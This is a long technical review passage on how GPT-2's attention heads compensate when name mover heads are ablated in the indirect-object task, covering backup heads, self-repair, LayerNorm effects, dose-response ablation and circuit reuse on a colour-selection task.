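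Gong and colleagues show that subtracting the change in step 1 from the change in step 3, logit by logit, gives the sum of all the interactions between the candidate and the removed heads. The score compares only the sizes of the two changes, so it depends on the interactions but isn't equal to their sum. With three name movers there are seven interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three together. Interactions matter a lot here, since removing all eleven heads lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while removing only the three name movers lowered it by 0.28 and removing only the eight backup heads lowered it by 0.30. The pairwise interactions, between the candidate and a single name mover, are nearly enough to identify the backups. A version of the score that left out the other interactions performed almost as well.

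### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues argue that some backups are impossible to recognise from ordinary measurements on the intact model. Their proof uses a small made-up model in which

logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *a*] × *w*

The vector *w* pushes the output toward the right answer. *q* is 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are removed, and *a* is the backup's activity, which is 1 unless the backup is ablated.

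With the name movers present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *a*, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to *a* is zero. The ablation effect and gradient are also zero for any head that is just as active but doesn't appear in the formula. A score that depends only on a head's activity, gradient and ablation effect is therefore the same for both heads. But when the name movers are removed, the bracket equals *a*, so the backup supplies the whole push while the other head still supplies nothing.

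The proof is valid, but it covers only those three kinds of measurement and requires a backup whose effect in the intact model is exactly zero. The backup heads in GPT-2 small have small but nonzero effects, and researchers can also look at where they attend.

### Finding the eight heads

The researchers tested the method by treating the list of eight backup heads as correct and ranking the 141 heads that aren't name movers. They ran 96 prompts built from one IOI template and repeated this with four samples of prompts. They removed heads by zero ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%, compared with 5% in the original study, which used mean ablation and 15 templates.

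They measured success by ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| How the ranking scores a head | Model used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating it | Intact | 0.603 |
| Gradient estimate of that effect (AtP* GradDrop) | Intact | 0.665 |
| How closely its activity follows the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
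| Attention from END to IO | Intact | 0.96 |
| Effect of ablating it | Without name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (CoAx) | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth as a ratio instead of a difference | Both | 0.984 |
| Change in its direct effect on the logit difference | Both | 0.971 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise the comparison between 0.941 and 0.665, the best result among methods that estimate a head's importance in the intact model. AtP* GradDrop is a gradient method that corrects for effects that cancel, so it should have had a better chance than most of detecting a backup. The comparison with 0.758 is more informative because both rankings use knowledge of which heads are the name movers. Measuring importance after the removal mixes heads that have become important with heads that always were, and subtracting the earlier effect separates them. The subtraction also works with other measures,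 and the same difference between two AtP* scores gave 0.938.

But the two best intact-model rankings in the table come close to CoAx or beat it. Before any removal, the backup heads' attention from END to the indirect object averages 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. This difference is enough to identify them quite well if one already knows what a name mover looks like. The heads are therefore fairly easy to detect by their attention, though hard to detect by their importance. However, attention can't show that a head will do more once the name movers are gone, so one still has to remove them to justify calling the head a "backup".

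A ranking can also have a high ROC-AUC despite many errors at the top, because ROC-AUC rises when the backups are placed above the many heads that do nothing on this task. Only four of the eight backups are among the eight heads with the highest CoAx scores, and six are among the top twenty.

Wang and colleagues drew up the reference list of backup heads from direct effects after the name movers were removed, using an arbitrary cut-off. Unsurprisingly, ranking heads by the change in their direct effect agrees well with that list. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any name movers. They took heads that attend to the indirect object and whose OV circuits copy names, then separated those with large direct contributions from those with small ones. The strong group was exactly the three name movers. The five heads in the weak group were three of the original backups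 plus 11.1 and 11.6.

CoAx scored 0.983 on the second list. After the removal, the five heads also increased their direct contributions by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.047 for similar heads in the same layers. These results make 11.1 and 11.6 good candidates for additional backup name movers. They also suggest that the original list may be wrong in some of the places where CoAx appeared to make errors.

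### Controls for the removed heads

The backups' response depends on which heads are missing, at least for the eight backups taken together. To test whether any serious damage would make them more influential, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much their removal changed the output, how much it hurt the task, and how late in the network they were. When these sets were removed instead of the name movers, CoAx recovered the backups at only about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Removing the four S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359.

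The method doesn't require removing all three name movers. Removing one gave a score of 0.94, and removing two gave 0.97. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers did more harm, and the score fell to 0.74 with four unrelated heads. Someone who applies the method to an unfamiliar circuit would do better to start with a short list of heads they are sure about.

All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method that simply ranked late heads highly would also score well. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in layers 9 to 11, CoAx scored 0.909 and single ablation 0.691. The result also holds when they change the ablation method (0.974 with averages and 0.961 with resampling) and when they hold the layer norms at their ordinary scale (0.983). The layer-norm test rules out the explanation that the heads score highly only because the layer norms amplify everything after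 a removal.

### Whether the heads do the compensating

A head could become more influential without helping to keep the answer right. To test for this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze eight other heads at the outputs they had produced at END in the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. If their response keeps Mary ahead of John, freezing them should lower the logit difference.

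Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 write the same thing with or without the name movers, so freezing them changes nothing and the other six must account for the whole drop. Freezing the eight heads with the highest CoAx scores lowered the logit difference by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the effect varied a lot.

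This is good evidence that the response of these heads helps the model, but freezing isn't a specific test for backups. Freezing the eight heads that AtP* GradDrop ranked highest caused a drop of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. A negative name mover such as head 10.7 would also score well on this test. It strongly lowers Mary's logit in the intact model, and freezing would keep it doing so after the name movers are removed. The top eight heads by change in direct effect often included 10.7, and freezing that set caused a drop of 1.62.

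The researchers also asked whether the circuit would be incomplete without the heads they found. They removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit run in isolation, and compared how far the logit difference fell in each. They call the gap between the two falls "incompleteness", which is 0 when the logit difference falls equally in both.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backup heads | 0.47 |
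| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight by CoAx | 0.24 |
| With the top eight by effect after removal | 0.18 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.47 to 0.24 means that the heads CoAx selects restore about half of the missing reaction, slightly more than the documented backups do. But the best result came from the heads with the largest effects after the removal, only one of which is a documented backup. Quite different sets of heads can apparently produce a small gap on this measure.

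Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and add a stricter comparison. They removed the name movers together with each selected set, and checked how closely the result matched removing the name movers and the eight documented backups. For CoAx, the logit difference was off by 0.99 on average, which they describe as a close match. This seems generous, since random sets were off by only 1.24, and the logit difference left after the documented removal was only about 1.27. The match in output probabilities was better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random sets.

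The remaining 1.27 means that, with all eleven heads gone, the model still makes Mary more than three times as probable as John. The eight backups are the heads whose compensation passed a threshold, and other heads must contribute too. When the name movers were removed, the backups' total direct effect rose by 1.11, and the total for the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose by 1.17.

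### Head 10.6

Head 10.6 is a typical backup name mover. In the intact model, it attends from END to the indirect object with a weight of 0.29, about half the average for the name movers, and contributes +0.07 directly to the logit difference. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, its direct contribution rose to +0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed close to zero.

Head 10.6 triples its contribution but still supplies only a quarter as much as the average name mover. The three name movers contribute 2.52 in total, or 0.84 each on average. No single backup head replaces the name movers, and 10.6's increase of 0.14 is about an eighth of the total increase across the eight backups.

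The backups write nearly as much in the intact model as they do after the removal, but little of that output favours Mary over John. Gong and colleagues call such heads "dormant", which is accurate only for their effect on the two names. After the removal, the output vectors of the eight backups were on average just 15% longer, while their total contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. If that average includes 9.0 and 9.7, which can't change, the outputs of the other six grew by about 20%.

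The backup heads also respond gradually rather than switching on at a particular point. When the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time, the backups' outputs grew by nearly equal amounts at each step.

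## What compensates for missing name movers, and by what mechanism

The eight backup heads provide only about half of the compensation when an experimenter removes the name movers. The negative name movers also contribute, because they lower Mary's score less when nothing predicts her name. The final LayerNorm and some MLP neurons can also offset the loss of a head.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair using the logit of the correct next token:

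self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If nothing later in the network reacted to the ablation, the logit would change by the same amount as the head's direct effect, and self-repair would be zero. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, which has almost no effect on this token, changes the direct effect by about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

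Self-repair can also exceed the head's direct effect, in which case the model predicts the correct token better without the head. Self-repair is normally negative for a head that lowers the correct token's logit, because removing the head raises the logit by less than expected. If a head raises the correct token's logit and self-repair is still negative, later components perform worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" and don't count it as repair.

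The definition measures how much the model compensates, but not by what mechanism. Self-repair is 0.3 whether a later head stops cancelling 0.3 of the ablated head's output or a head that wrote nothing before starts to write 0.3. Much of the disagreement about self-repair is over which description fits a given component.

### Less suppression from heads 10.7 and 11.10

The negative name movers were cancelling part of the name movers' output. They suppress a name that earlier heads predict, so removing the name movers leaves them with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair on IOI sentences this accounts for. For each component after the name movers, they compared its direct effect on the logit difference before the ablation (*x*) and after it (*y*):

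share of the repair = (*y* − *x*) / (sum of *y* − *x* over all later components)

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. A head can contribute to this figure without favouring Mary. In a hypothetical case, a head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 contributes as much to the repair as one that goes from 0 to 1.

The denominator is a net change, so components that move in the opposite direction make the remaining shares larger. It is also not entirely clear which heads the researchers ablated, because the text mentions three name movers but the figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. This doesn't affect the input to 10.7, which can't receive anything from 10.0, but it could affect 11.10.

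McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 39% to copy suppression. That seems fair, because the two heads lost almost all their preference for Mary when the researchers replaced only the heads' input from the name movers.

### How name movers hold the backup heads back

The backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| Heads | Attention to Mary when the name movers write her name | Effect of attending to Mary | Change when the name movers are gone |
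|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers | More | Lowers her logit | Less attention, so less suppression |
| Backup name movers | Less | Raises her logit | More attention, so more copying |

Both changes favour Mary. McDougall and colleagues tested this account on the weights alone, without running the model on any sentence. The test looks at query composition, which is the effect of one head's output on the query of a later head. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, it works like this:

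1. Take the effective embedding of a name, which is the first MLP's output for that token, and multiply it by the name mover's W_OV. This is what the name mover would write if it attended only to that name.
2. Use the result as the input to the later head's query, and compute the attention score for a name in the context.
3. Repeat this for all combinations of 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.
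4. For each name in the context, rank the 141 copied names by the score, and find the rank of the matching name.

As a formula, with *p* the copied name and *t* the name in the context,

score = (W_OV × e(*p*)) · W_QK × e(*t*)

A median rank close to 1 for the matching name means that copying "Mary" draws the later head toward "Mary", while a rank close to 141 means that it steers the head away from her. Copying a name drew the negative heads toward that name and steered the backups away from it. The test is idealised, since a name mover in layer 9 reads much more than the first MLP's output, but it suggests that the name movers inhibit the backups even in the intact model.

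It is less clear what the backup heads read from the name movers. McDougall and colleagues tested the role of Mary's unembedding direction, along which a prediction of her name appears in the residual stream. They took the change that an ablation makes to the name movers' output and inserted it into the queries of later heads, once with only the part along that direction and once with only the rest. They also ablated head 10.7, because head 11.10 compensates for it. Most backup heads responded about the same when the unembedding direction was left out.

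A second experiment supports this conclusion. McDougall and colleagues added increasing multiples of head 9.9's output to the stream from which a later head computes its query. If backup heads avoided whatever name the model predicts, their attention to Mary should have fallen steadily as the researchers added more of her unembedding direction, but it didn't. The backups apparently respond to something else that the name movers write, and the researchers don't know what it is. This is a bigger gap than in the account of head 10.7, whose attention does increase with the unembedding direction alone.

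### The final LayerNorm

The final LayerNorm can produce self-repair even when no later attention head or MLP changes its output. Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all self-repair to come from these components.

Let *r* be the final residual stream, *u* the unembedding direction of the correct token, and *S* the number by which the norm divides the stream. The logit is then *r* · *u* / *S*. Suppose that ablating a head changes the stream by *d* and the divisor to *S*′, and that nothing else reacts. The new logit is (*r* + *d*) · *u* / *S*′. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor, is *d* · *u* / *S*. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

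change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × (change in direct effect)

If one also subtracts the change in direct effect, what remains is the self-repair:

self-repair = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect)

In an invented example, the logit is 10, the head's direct effect changes by −0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect, although no head or neuron behaves differently. A 2% change in scale matters this much because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's share of it.

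The divisor usually shrinks because a useful head tends to write in a direction the stream already points in, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer, which only the final norm follows, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping.

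On IOI sentences, the same formula applies to the logit difference, which is smaller than the logit in this example. If the difference is 3.56 and the ablated head contributed 1, the same 2% change in scale restores only about 0.05. Rescaling also can't change which name is ahead. It is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Mary stays ahead without the name movers. Gong and colleagues could still identify the backup heads when they held the norms at their ordinary scale.

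Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at around 30%, but they describe this figure in two ways. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, using the tokens where the head mattered most and capping each token's share between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they call it a share of the self-repair. In their example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% would be 0.15 by the first description and 0.09 by the second. The cap also affects the estimate a lot, because LayerNorm often restored more than the head's whole direct effect, and the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. The researchers treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

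### Neurons that stop erasing

Research on self-repair in MLPs goes back to McGrath and colleagues, who studied whole layers of a Chinchilla model. They found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, which they called the "Hydra effect". An ablation usually affected only a few later layers. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's top predicted token.

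Rushing and Nanda call it "erasure" when a later component responds to an earlier component's output by cancelling part of it. Removing the earlier component may stop the cancelling, and they call the resulting self-repair "anti-erasure". Copy suppression produces the same pattern in an attention head.

To find individual neurons that do this, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M, took the tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and picked the neuron that contributed most to each repair. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one after it. The layer as a whole nearly always had a positive effect, so a study of whole layers could easily miss the erasure. But picking the neuron whose contribution rose most also favours neurons that started low, so some of this pattern could come from the selection.

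A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt, though. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that mostly cancel out.

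### Self-repair on ordinary text

Most of the early evidence came from IOI sentences or factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text, in models from families including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, on average. Many late heads in the other models also showed self-repair.

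The repair was incomplete on average, and it varied a lot from token to token. In Pythia-410M, for instance, two heads that looked well repaired on average had almost no repair on some tokens and more than enough on others. Another head in the model had large direct effects, but these hardly predicted how far the logit fell when the researchers ablated the head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as "self-repair restores 70% of every late head's effect", could be right, and that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

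On most tasks, a few heads matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually still stands out when incomplete repair hides half of its effect. Borderline heads are easier to miss, because the amount of repair differs between them. The three name movers are also difficult to detect, since removing them together lowered the logit difference by only 5% in the original study.

### Ablation as a dose

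An ordinary ablation compares the model with and without the head, so it can't show whether a later component switches on at some point between those two states or responds in proportion throughout. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu vary the strength of the intervention to distinguish these possibilities.

They start with two prompts that have different right answers, such as an IOI sentence and the same sentence with the names exchanged. Let *a* be the activity of the component under study on the first prompt, *a*′ its activity on the second, and *m* the midpoint between them. If an experimenter sets the activity to *v*, the dose is

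dose = 2 × (*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the information about which answer is right, and −1 gives the component its activity from the other prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity is 3 when the answer is Mary and 1 when it is John. A mean ablation that sets the activity to 2 is then a dose of 0. When the answer is Mary, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which changes the activity more than using its value from the other prompt does. With these standard methods, experimenters don't choose the dose, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

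The researchers propose that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

contribution = own + gain × dose

The researchers measure the later component's contribution by replacing its output with its output on the other prompt and recording how far the preference for the right answer falls. The "own" term is the component's contribution at a dose of 0. They call the component a "counterweight" if its gain is negative, meaning it contributes more as the earlier signal weakens, and a "relay" if its gain is positive.

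On IOI sentences, they changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, with 300 pairs of prompts at each dose. They then measured ten heads in later layers, which can respond:

| Head | Role | Gain (standard error) | Follows the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 (0.021) | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 (0.010) | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 (0.006) | Yes |
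| 11.6 | Possible backup | −0.058 (0.005) | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 (0.012) | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (0.025) | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 (0.002) | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 (0.007) | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (0.007) | No clear response |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (0.006) | No clear response |

All seven heads that follow the line have negative gains, but a head can have a negative gain without lowering Mary's logit. Head 10.0, for example, copies Mary but contributes slightly less when 9.6 and 9.9 are already writing her name. Head 10.7's gain is seven times the next largest. When the dose falls from 1 to 0, its contribution to the right answer rises by about 0.89, compared with 0.13 for head 11.2. These gains include effects that pass through later heads, so their sum can't be compared directly with the 39% figure.

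Head 11.10's response is curved because the head partly follows head 10.7, whose own output changes with the dose. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, 11.10's response became nearly straight (R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97), and its gain went from −0.070 to −0.270. The paper's main table gives the starting gain as −0.035 rather than −0.070, and it isn't clear why. With either starting value, 10.7 seems to hide much of 11.10's response to the name movers.

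### How good the fit is

The median R² for the seven heads is 0.971, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, the researchers fitted each line to only three doses, which makes a high R² easier to get. As a better test, they fixed the lines and then took new measurements at doses of ½ and −½. Only two of the 40 new averages were more than two standard errors from the line, both for head 10.7.

These new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so a gentle curve could also have passed the test. The researchers tried this comparison in four larger models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In these models, 68 of 81 later components had a clear gain, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. A curve predicted responses at the held-out doses considerably better than a line did, but the responses curved only slightly. There is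 good evidence that responses are smooth and roughly proportional, but weaker evidence that they are exactly linear.

The count of seven on IOI sentences also depends on the analysis. With a different reference for the replacement output, all ten heads had significant gains, although the predictions for new doses were less accurate. When the researchers instead left out the ordinary state (a dose of 1), two of the heads in layers 10 and 11 no longer had significant gains, but head 8.10, which comes before the name movers, now did. Heads with large gains, such as 10.7 and 11.2, are safer examples than 10.10.

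Differences in dose may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Even mean ablation put head 9.6 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Resample ablation should vary more, because the replacement may come from a prompt with the same answer or the opposite one. This explanation is plausible, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does not test it on ordinary text.

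### Dormant heads or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu conclude that self-repair releases an opposition that was already there. On this view, describing backup heads as dormant until an ablation recruits them is misleading. A dormant head's contribution would stay flat until the name movers' signal fell below some level and then start to rise, but the contributions of the seven heads begin to change as soon as the signal weakens.

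The weights also support this. For the ten heads, the researchers compared the size of the gain with how strongly the name movers' output can affect each head's query, key and value. Only the effect on the query clearly correlated with the gain (a rank correlation of 0.82, against −0.25 and −0.26 for the other two). Ten heads is a small sample, but McDougall and colleagues had already found, by a different method, that the name movers' output changes where later heads attend. In both accounts, the name movers have this effect in the intact model.

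Heads 10.6 and 10.1 are harder to explain this way. Neither responded clearly to the dose, yet head 10.6's direct effect on the logit difference tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. The results may differ because the two experiments remove different things. At any dose between 1 and −1, heads 9.6 and 9.9 still write some mixture of "Mary" and "John", whereas under zero ablation they write no name. A head that responds to the absence of any copied name would therefore respond to the ablation but not to the dose. The experiments also used different prompts and measures, so this is only a guess.

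The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no connection to the signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Placing every ablation on a single line also works only for a single number, such as one neuron's activity. A head writes a vector, and the zero vector doesn't generally lie on the line between two others. The paper extends the argument to several dimensions by assuming that responses are linear.

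Still, a sudden switch looks unlikely even for zero ablation. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in equal steps, the backups' outputs grew by nearly the same amount at each step. "Backup" is a reasonable name for what these heads contribute after an ablation, as long as it doesn't imply that they detect a failure and respond to it.

Self-repair probably has more than one explanation, because several mechanisms can produce a negative gain. Head 10.7 has a negative gain because it suppresses Mary less, and head 11.2 probably has one because it attends to Mary more. The straight line describes how both contributions change but doesn't explain either change. It also leaves out LayerNorm, which can restore part of a logit even if no later component responds.

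### Why the two LayerNorm figures differ

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that LayerNorm explains at most 4.5% of the changes its researchers checked. Rushing and Nanda's 30% measures something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The 30% is LayerNorm's effect on the whole logit, divided by the direct effect of the ablated head. The 4.5% is its effect on one later component's contribution, divided by the total change in that contribution. In the invented case above, a 2% change in scale restored 0.19 of the 0.5 that the head had contributed. If a later neuron's contribution in that case goes from −0.3 to +0.1 after the ablation, the change in scale accounts for only 0.02 × −0.3 = −0.006, which is in the opposite direction to the total change of +0.4. So LayerNorm could restore 38% of a head's direct effect while explaining almost none of a given neuron's response.

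The interventions also differ, since ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream but swapping in activity from another prompt needn't do so. On true statements, large doses made the stream longer in Gemma and Qwen, which weakens every contribution instead of amplifying it. The 4.5% also comes from just three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The researchers say this check doesn't carry over to deletion, where they accept that LayerNorm repair is real. The check therefore doesn't measure LayerNorm's role when someone removes the name movers from GPT-2 small.

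### Why models repair themselves

Self-repair can arise without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in models trained without dropout, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were also trained without it. Dropout could still have contributed to the backup name movers in GPT-2, which OpenAI trained with it, because a network that randomly loses parts during training might learn to keep spares. To find out whether dropout strengthens self-repair, one would have to train the same model with and without it.

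Some self-repair may have no purpose. LayerNorm repair follows from the arithmetic of the norm. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but they now suspect that other cases are also side effects of putting a model into states that no real text would produce. Relief of suppression can be a side effect too. Head 10.7 is useful on ordinary text because it corrects excessive copying, and it would compensate for missing name movers even if training had never rewarded that.

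Rushing and Nanda's more speculative explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers update the current prediction in the residual stream in ways that tend to reduce its remaining error. Several heads might then be able to copy a name. The first one to receive the signal that a name should come next would copy the name and also write something that marks the copying as done. If an experimenter removed that head, the signal would still be there, and a later head would copy the name instead.

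Feeding the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into its own input lowered the head's direct effect, and multiplying that output by a larger factor lowered it further. The researchers call such heads "self-repressing". This is one piece of evidence that a head's output also signals that the job is done. However, other heads became stronger when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both effects.

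Rushing and Nanda also report that backup name movers move names on more general text, even with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups started to move names. This shows the two groups can respond to the same input. But they note that the intervention is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP in between. It therefore also removes the name movers' output, so it adds less to the original ablation result than it first seems to.

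The hypothesis also only partly fits the order of the layers. Rushing and Nanda describe the name movers as coming before the backups, but backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and can't respond to their output. In the dose results, heads such as 11.2 respond when Mary and John are exchanged. A signal that meant only "a name has been copied" would be the same for both names, so at least part of what these heads read must depend on which name the name movers copied.

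Rushing and Nanda mention, without giving measurements, that the model doesn't appear to compensate for the loss of previous token heads or induction heads. They suggest that a model may need these heads' basic operations on every prompt and so dedicate heads to them. They also count the S-inhibition heads as evidence against the hypothesis, because a circuit in which one group of heads steers another depends on a particular order of steps and can't easily be repeated from layer to layer.

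## The three roles in other tasks, in other models and during training

Wang and colleagues named the three roles after what the heads do with names in one kind of sentence, in one model. The same heads might treat other tokens the same way, in which case "name" is too narrow a label. The roles might also be specific to GPT-2 small, or to the end of its training. Of the three roles, copying persists best when the task or the model changes. Other models also have heads that lower a token's score, but those heads often lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model choose the right one.

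### Tokens that aren't names

The first sign that these roles extend beyond names came from the repeated sequences of random tokens. On these sequences, most of the heads that act on the output in the IOI circuit also affected the next token's score, and the negative name movers lowered it, as anti-induction heads do.

McDougall and colleagues group anti-induction heads and negative name movers as "negative heads", defined as heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular completions. Head 10.7 ranks first on both behaviours, which supports this grouping. If the behaviours were unrelated, the chance of the same head ranking first on both would be only 1 in 144.

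A repeated random sequence has only one obvious continuation, though, while an IOI sentence contains two candidate names. A closer comparison needs a task in which the model chooses between several candidates that aren't names.

### Choosing a colour from a list

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by the same three researchers as *Talking Heads*, makes this comparison in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, because GPT-2 small does too poorly on the second task to be useful. The researchers first used path patching on 1,000 sentences to trace the IOI circuit again in the larger model, and found the same kinds of heads. The model preferred the right name every time.

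The second task is Colored Objects. Each prompt begins with a solved example to show the model that the answer should be a colour. The prompt then lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but picked the right one 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

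Path patching showed a similar sequence of steps in the two tasks:

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | The subject's name occurs twice | The object in the question occurred in the list |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from the subject | "Content gatherer" heads steer them toward the right object's colour |
| Write the answer | Mover heads copy the other name | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour |
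| Lower a wrong answer | Head 19.1 lowers the subject | Head 19.1 has almost no effect |

The content gatherer heads (mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the question. Blocking that attention reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking the attention of random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Repetition steers the mover heads toward a position in Colored Objects and away from one in IOI.

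Mover heads 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 matter in both tasks. Head 18.5 is much more important for names than for colours. Head 15.14 is the most important for colours, where it accounts for 28% of the logit difference. In both tasks, the more a mover attended to a word, the more its output pointed toward that word.

### How much of the circuit the two tasks share

The researchers report that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, when they keep the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. Three inhibition heads and head 19.1 appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. The 32 is therefore the total number of different heads across both circuits. Of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit, 25 (89%) are also in the IOI circuit.

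Two other tasks give a rough baseline for the overlap. In one, the model completes a phrase about a war that began in 1732 with a plausible end year, and only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for this task are also in the IOI circuit. In the other, the model names the capital of a country, and 4 of the 16 components in the circuit are in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. These circuits include MLPs as well as heads, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable with 78%, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

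The researchers chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. The 78% overlap is therefore good evidence that two tasks that both involve picking from a list can share most of their heads, but it doesn't show how many heads two arbitrary tasks would share.

Mover heads don't always copy the token they attend to. In the capitals task, four of the seven attention heads that write the answer are movers from the other tasks, including 19.15. They attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. Early MLPs add information about the country to the residual stream at "France", and the heads move some of it to the output. On IOI sentences, mover heads do copy the token they attend to, presumably because the most relevant information at "Mary" is the name itself.

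Mover heads can also be biased towards particular words. Head 19.15, for example, copies "brown" too readily, even when the colour appears only in the solved example, and this caused a large share of the model's errors.

### Repairing the wrong answers

On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads attend to the colours in the list and to the answer in the solved example, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Patching them improved the model's preference for the right answer by about 1 to 3%. The researchers reasoned that the heads might help if they attended only to the wrong colours, as they attend to the repeated name in IOI.

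They tested this by setting the attention of inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and of negative head 19.1 by hand. If the question was about the blue pencil, they split each head's attention equally between "black" and "yellow". The rest of the model ran as usual.

| Heads with attention set by hand | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
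| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention corrected most of the errors and caused no new ones. But the experimenters had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the 93.7% doesn't mean that GPT-2 medium could solve the task with a small adjustment. The result for head 19.1 is also not very surprising, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

The mover heads' response is more informative, because the intervention did not set their attention directly. On prompts the model already got right, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average and to the right one rose by 2.7. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Inhibition heads that steer movers away from a repeated name can therefore also steer them away from an unrepeated colour. This is good evidence that inhibition and copying form a general mechanism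 for choosing among words in the context, which GPT-2 medium sometimes fails to use properly.

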